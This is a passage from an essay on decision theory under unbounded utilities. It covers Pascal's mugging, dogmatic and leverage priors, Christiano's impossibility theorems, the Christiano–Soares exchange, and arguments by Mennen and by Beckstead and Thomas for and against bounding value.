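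*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by the paper, treats results like these as a reason to do without decision theory when values become huge, as people did for most of history. A person can do that, but the designers of a machine would have to specify when the theory stops applying and what replaces it.

### When the odds are doubtful

The dogmatic prior does not help with the devil's tickets, because the story stipulates each ticket's probability. A prior matters only when the agent has to work out the probabilities for itself. The forum post accepts this and calls the proposal a loophole in Beckstead and Thomas's argument rather than a flaw.

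Real offers seldom come with guaranteed odds. Suppose the agent has only the devil's word that his tickets are good. It trusts him completely about prizes of up to 1,000 years, but thinks the chance that he can deliver a larger prize of N years is 1,000/N. The agent makes the first three trades, which give it an expected 997 years. The fourth ticket promises 10,000 years, but the agent thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the devil can deliver them, so the trade would lower the expected number of years to 996. The fifth would lower it to 995. The agent therefore stops after three trades and will very probably live for another thousand years. It would still make all 50,000 trades if it were sure of the odds.

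A defender of the dogmatic prior can thus accept recklessness in principle and still refuse nearly every reckless offer in practice. Beckstead and Thomas give this position some support. They suggest that people may distrust long shots because in real life they would worry about tricks, hallucinations and weak evidence, and that reckless choices might be reasonable if none of these could occur.

Beckstead and Thomas are more troubled by infinite payoffs. If a reckless agent prefers some chance of an enormous finite prize to any sure finite good, it must also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. It will therefore pursue any possibility of an infinite payoff, however remote. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way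 to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will keep looking for as long as any doubt remains, which may be forever. If they give infinite payoffs zero probability, they can build the utopia, but no discovery could convince them that infinite value is possible, even if it is.

### Christiano's theorems

Both Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma and the gamble that beats all its own prizes rely on transitivity. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without it. He considers preferences over probability distributions, which he calls lotteries, and does not assume that the agent has a utility function or can compare every pair of lotteries. His first theorem shows that no preferences satisfy all of these conditions:

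- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, in the sense that the agent prefers a coin toss between nothing and the next outcome to being sure of the present one.
- If the agent replaces every prize in a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better. Christiano calls this dominance.

To see why, suppose the possible outcomes are saving 0 lives, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, tripling each time after 1.

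1. Take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 life, an 1/8 chance of saving 3, a 1/16 chance of saving 9 and so on.
2. Replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Instead of nothing, the agent gets half a chance of saving 1 life. Instead of saving 1, it gets half a chance of saving 3. Every one of these changes is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better.
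3. Add up the chances in the new lottery. The chance of saving nobody is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which comes to 1/2. The chance of saving 1 life is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of saving 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8.
4. These are the chances in the original lottery, so the lottery is better than itself.

The second theorem applies if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It assumes only a weaker form of dominance, under which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. A lottery might save 1 life with probability 1/2, lose 3 with probability 1/4, save 9 with probability 1/8, lose 27 with probability 1/16 and so on. Pairing each gain with the next loss (1 with 3, 9 with 27) makes every pair worse than nothing, because the loss is three times as large and half as likely. The lottery is therefore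 worse than nothing. Pairing each loss with the next gain instead (3 with 9, 27 with 81) makes every pair better than nothing. The first prize, which is left over, is also better than nothing, so the lottery is better than nothing.

Christiano later became more willing to give up dominance, so he proved a third result without it. The lottery alternates between saving and losing lives, such as saving 1, losing 2, saving 4 and losing 8, and each outcome exactly offsets the one before it. The agent is indifferent between nothing and each pair of consecutive outcomes, and he assumes that it must then be indifferent between nothing and any mixture of those pairs. If the pairing starts with the first outcome, the whole lottery is exactly as good as nothing. If it starts with the second, everything after the first outcome is as good as nothing, which leaves a half chance of saving a life with nothing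 to offset it.

Christiano thinks the easiest response is to deny that outcomes can get better without limit. He recognises that someone with unlimited preferences cannot simply drop them, and he considers several other responses. An agent could treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but it would then be indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world. It could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but its preferences can then reverse when mixing lotteries pushes a probability below that threshold. For someone committed to unlimited value, he finds it most appealing to stop representing uncertainty with probability distributions and build another theory of choice.

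### The exchange with Soares

The lotteries that lead to contradictions all have infinitely many possible prizes, so a leverage penalty might rule them out. An early reader of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* remarked that unbounded utilities cause no trouble if extremely good and bad events are sufficiently improbable. An agent could consider only lotteries with finite expected utility. Mixing two such lotteries, or updating one on evidence, gives another. This restriction excludes the lottery in the first theorem, because its prizes triple while their probabilities only halve.

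Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, developed this objection. He doubted that an agent must have preferences over every mixture of an infinite list of lotteries. He was not enthusiastic about a penalty that divides a probability by 3↑↑↑3 by hand, and hoped instead that a better account of how to reason as a part of the world would make long St Petersburg games less probable than their short descriptions suggest.

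Christiano agreed that one could reasonably reject preferences over all possible lotteries, but he thought our actual beliefs look like a St Petersburg lottery. Universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seemed to him only about 2^1000 times less likely than our own. A prior with a finite expected population would have to make them less likely by a factor on the order of 3↑↑↑3. He had heard people argue from the self-indication assumption (SIA) that we should be confident the world is gigantic, but had never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be perfectly confident it is not.

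This is a strong objection to any prior that makes large populations improbable in themselves, as a speed prior does. It does not count against Hanson's argument in the same way, because his penalty applies to the agent's influence, not the size of the universe. The agent's expected influence can be finite even if the expected population is not. Christiano made nearly the same distinction. He thought a leverage penalty suited claims about the impact of one's own decisions, but his theorems are about how to value whole universes. If an agent chooses on behalf of all its copies, the penalty therefore does not protect it from the theorems.

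Christiano used examples from cosmology to show that the problem does not depend on muggers. He thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that civilisations could compute with almost no loss of energy and so last long enough for more than 10^100 times as many happy lives. In his view, there might be a 1 percent chance that such civilisations would also get exponential returns on whatever they gathered early, which would make it urgent to settle space quickly. There might also be a 20 percent chance that space is exponentially larger than we can see and full of civilisations like ours, in which case avoiding extinction would matter more than speed. Someone who counts lives without limit has to act on whichever possibility contains the most lives, and a combination of two or three always contains more. Christiano said he gave up unbounded utilities because of questions like these, not because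 of impossibility proofs.

Soares answered that regions we cannot reach should not affect what we do, and that a civilisation's ability to correct errors would limit how long it could keep computing. He could accept numbers like 10^1000, but thought that much larger ones would require overturning modern physics. He advised disregarding 3↑↑↑3 happy people until we have the same kind of reason to think they depend on us as we now have for 10^50 people.

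These replies weaken the cosmological examples more than they weaken the theorems. Christiano pointed out that contradictory preferences are a bad sign even if the situations that expose them can never arise. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, learning that B is physically impossible does not make their judgement trustworthy. Soares mostly agreed. He said that if value turns out to be unlimited, he would expect some future theory to explain why a St Petersburg gamble is not a meaningful offer, but he did not claim to have such a theory. He kept bounded utility fairly high on his list of possible answers.

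### Mennen's case for a limit

Alex Mennen argued for bounded utility in 2017, in the essay where he criticised the leverage penalty. He thinks the penalty is designed to protect the linear utility hypothesis, and that hardly anybody's preferences fit that hypothesis. Suppose humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has an expected 10^101 lives, ten times as many as the safe option. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the safe option. A leverage penalty cannot explain that choice, because the probabilities are ordinary and the gamble doesn't depend on a stranger's claim.

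One critic suggested that people might regard an empty universe as especially bad. Mennen replied that the hypothesis would still fail, because he could raise both populations until any fixed penalty for extinction became negligible. Another critic suspected that people compare the exponents, 100 and 102, instead of the populations, and said he would tentatively take the gamble. Mennen agreed that people are often irrationally insensitive to large numbers, but he could not accept that they ought to risk everything after winning so much.

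His example is good evidence that value does not rise in proportion to population, but it does not show that value has an upper limit. Someone whose utility is the number of zeros in the population figure gets 100 from the safe option and an expected 10.2 from the gamble, so they also choose the safe option. Their utility is still unbounded, so a mugger can persuade them by naming a number with enough zeros.

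Mennen's evidence for the limit itself is that most people say they would refuse the mugger whatever he promised. Like his reading of Yudkowsky's unease, this assumes that they are rejecting the trade rather than disbelieving the mugger's story.

A reader of Mennen's essay gave a more general argument. Economists and philosophers justify maximising expected utility with theorems showing that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they were doing so. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern covers gambles with finitely many outcomes. Savage's also covers infinite gambles, but the utility functions it produces are always bounded. So neither theorem supports using unbounded utility to rank infinite gambles. This is awkward for the defence of dogmatic priors, which borrowed Savage's account of probability, because someone who accepts the rest of his theory already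 has a bounded utility function and much less need for a special prior.

### Where the limit goes and what it costs

*Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests a simple way to limit value. An agent could add up everyone's welfare, apply a bounded increasing function such as the arctangent, and maximise the expected result. The arctangent rises almost linearly at first, then flattens out just below 1.58. The method works for any gamble over finite populations, but not for infinite ones.

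The hard part is choosing the scale. Suppose the world contains 8 billion lives and the agent values them at the arctangent of their number divided by 10 billion. A mugger's promise can then be worth at most about 15 billion lives at today's value. If saving a life costs $5,000, the agent refuses to pay five dollars for any promise with a probability below about 7 × 10^-14. A story of 44 bits or more is too improbable, whatever number it contains. But this agent also cares little whether humanity settles the galaxy. If it divides by 10^50 instead, to give such a future weight, a promise can be worth up to 1.6 × 10^50 lives. It then pays any mugger whose story takes fewer than about 177 bits, including the 100-bit Matrix Lord.

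If total value is limited, the importance of helping people here also depends on what happened far away. With the scale of 10 billion, learning that a trillion happy people once lived in a remote galaxy would cut the value of saving a life on Earth by a factor of about 6,000. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that relieving extreme poverty could become trivial for this reason. In *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen replies that distant facts sometimes matter. If Alice and Bob are both in danger and only one can be saved, he thinks it counts in Bob's favour that an exact copy of Alice is safely on her way to another planet. That is plausible for copies, but it does not explain why the lives of unrelated strangers should make poverty on Earth matter less.

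Christiano accepts this kind of dependence because he doubts that a universe's size matters much to its value. He might care twice as much about a universe of 10^30 people as about an equally simple one of 10^20, but certainly not 10^10 times as much. Each person therefore counts for less in the larger universe, which Soares found counterintuitive.

A bounded agent can also be strangely cautious when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fair coin toss in which heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In a second version, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second. If the value of 10^10 years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent prefers the first version. It gives up an even chance of 10^70 times as much happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

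Putting a limit on value doesn't stop an agent from betting on long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that its past was just as good. The government can modestly benefit everyone alive, or it can fund a scheme that benefits a few people and works only if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. Helping everyone achieves almost nothing if the past was good, because total value is then already near its limit, but there is still room for improvement if the past was terrible. A bounded agent may therefore choose the scheme, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

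Finally, an agent may be unsure whether value has a limit. Suppose it is 99 percent confident in the arctangent utility function and 1 percent confident that the value of lives simply adds up. Many philosophers think that people should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. If the agent does this and also prefers any option that one of its theories ranks higher and none ranks lower, Beckstead and Thomas show, using a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that its utility must be a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities. A sum with one unbounded part is unbounded, so the agent is reckless however small its doubt. The combined penalty failed for a similar reason when the agent gave a millionth of its belief to a plain complexity prior. The agent can avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most credible, but a slight change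 in its confidence could then reverse its choices.
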